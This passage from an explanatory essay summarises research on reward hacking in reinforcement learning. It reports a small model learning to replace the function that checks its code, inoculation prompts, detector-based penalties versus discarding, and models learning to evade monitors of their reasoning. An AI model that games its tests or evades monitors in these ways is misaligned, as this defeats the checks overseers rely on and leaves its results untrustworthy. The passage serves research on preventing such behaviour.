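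The benchmark *Steering RL Training* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The experimenters rewarded the model for solving programming problems that were fairly difficult for it. The prompt named the function that would check its solution, and a loophole let the model replace that function with its own. Before training, the model replaced the function or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. It discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, it got its reward by gaming the check 79% of the time, and another 14% of the time it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function.

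The inoculation prompts differed in how they presented gaming. In one, the experimenters told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests. In another, they said that the developers wanted to find weaknesses in the task before using it for training, and invited the model to exploit any loophole. They could also add a description of the loophole itself. As expected, almost all of the models learned to game during training. When the experimenters then removed the prompts, some models rarely gamed, while others did so nearly as much as they would have without inoculation. The prompt that reduced gaming the most also harmed the model's coding the most.

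Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had better results, but on a different question. When it used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning on a larger model, learning to game tests no longer led to other kinds of misconduct, though the model could still game its tests. This fits the idea that the prompt changes what gaming a test means to the model, since a model that cheats with permission has less reason to think of itself as a cheat.

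A developer could also reverse the re-contextualization in the 2025 experiment by collecting answers under a prompt that forbids gaming and then training on them under a prompt that permits it. The examples would show a model that stays honest even though it has permission to cheat. In both methods, the reward function has no input for motives, but the developer influences the motive by choosing the circumstances in which the rewarded act takes place.

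### Penalising or discarding what a detector flags

A more direct method is to use a detector during training. *Steering RL Training* compares two ways to respond when the detector flags an attempt as gaming. The experimenters either subtract a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or discard the attempt so that it doesn't affect the update.

The model tries each problem 16 times, and training again compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. A group of four shows how the two methods differ. Say one attempt is honest and correct, one games the check, and two are simply wrong.

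| | Honest and correct | Gamed | Wrong (each) | Average | Push on the gamed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Penalty | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Discarding | 1 | – | 0 | 0.33 | None |

Penalizing an attempt flagged as gaming teaches the model to avoid gaming, while discarding the attempt only stops the model from learning to game. But a penalty makes the detector's mistakes more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags an honest solution, a penalty discourages whatever good coding the solution contains, while discarding it only wastes an example.

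The experimenters tried several detectors, with three training runs for each combination. The first was given the true label for whether each attempt was gaming, and they made less accurate versions by flipping some of those labels. They also used a linear probe on the model's activations and a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, that read the model's code.

| Detector | Accuracy in training | Gaming after penalties | Gaming after discarding |
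|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% |
| True labels, some flipped | 90% | 15% on average; one run learned to game | More than with penalties |
| Linear probe | About 80% | 0%; no run learned to game | One run learned to game |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | Mostly prevented | Two of three runs learned to game |

Penalising attempts prevented gaming more reliably than discarding them. Across all the detectors, gaming rose above 20% in four runs that discarded attempts and in one that penalised them. Discarding did slightly less harm to the model's coding, with scores 2.3% higher for detectors of the same quality. There were few runs, and their results tended to be either near zero or very bad, so the exact figures for any one combination don't mean much.

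Even with true labels, gaming rose slightly when the experimenters discarded every gamed attempt. They attribute this to attempts in which the model solved the problem but also tried to replace the checking function. The detector passed these attempts because the solutions were correct, so the model kept earning rewards despite its bad aim, and that aim gradually became more common. This looks like the effect of the honest answers in the 2025 experiment, and here it appeared in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's written reasoning switched off.

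The probe's success supports the same conclusion. It classified fewer attempts correctly than the 90% detector, yet penalties based on it prevented gaming completely. The experimenters suggest that it may have picked up early signs of gaming in the activations, before the model's code qualified as gaming, though they say more work is needed to confirm this. If it did, the probe was closer to a detector of intentions than the detector based on true labels, and was more useful for that reason.

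The size of the penalty matters too. If a detector catches 90% of gamed attempts and the penalty equals the reward of 1, gaming still gets an average reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while a wrong answer gets 0. On problems the model rarely solves, this difference can be enough for training to reinforce gaming. A penalty above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, would make gaming worse than failing. One of the runs with penalties failed in roughly this way. Discarding flagged attempts can fail when the detector flags too many, because the few gamed attempts it misses then make up a large share of those that remain.

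### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

These results seem to support a reward that also depends on the model's reasoning, but AI companies are usually advised against using one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Byrnes quotes with approval, calls training on the evidence of how a model thinks "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that companies should train only on the final output because they need the other evidence to detect misbehavior. OpenAI, which has relied on such evidence, has shown that models can learn to evade a monitor of their reasoning when training rewards them for satisfying it.

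So a developer has to choose between two risks. If the reward ignores the reasoning, it may strengthen bad reasons that happen to come before good results. If it depends on the reasoning, the developer may no longer be able to tell good reasons from bad ones. A good argument for preferring the first risk is that it leaves evidence. In the 2025 experiment, anyone who read the examples could see the model thinking about how to pass a faulty test.

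The probe in *Steering RL Training* is a partial counterexample to the advice not to train against detectors, because it still worked when the experimenters trained against it. But they trained a small model for only 200 steps, on a task with one known loophole. In the runs where the model did end up gaming the task, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. There were too few such runs to show that the model was learning to evade the detectors. Anthropic has also found that penalties can work in a large model when the detector has access to the true labels, but developers seldom have those outside an experiment.

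Some methods let developers influence a model's reasons without scoring them at every step. A reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay describes one in which an automated process repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, but not its weights, to improve its results. When the process ends, the developers read the instructions. If they find something they don't want the model to do, they can edit the instructions, or change the task and start again. The process isn't rewarded for making the instructions look harmless, because nobody judges them until it has finished. The method depends on the instructions staying in language that people understand as well as the model does, which may not hold for much more capable systems.
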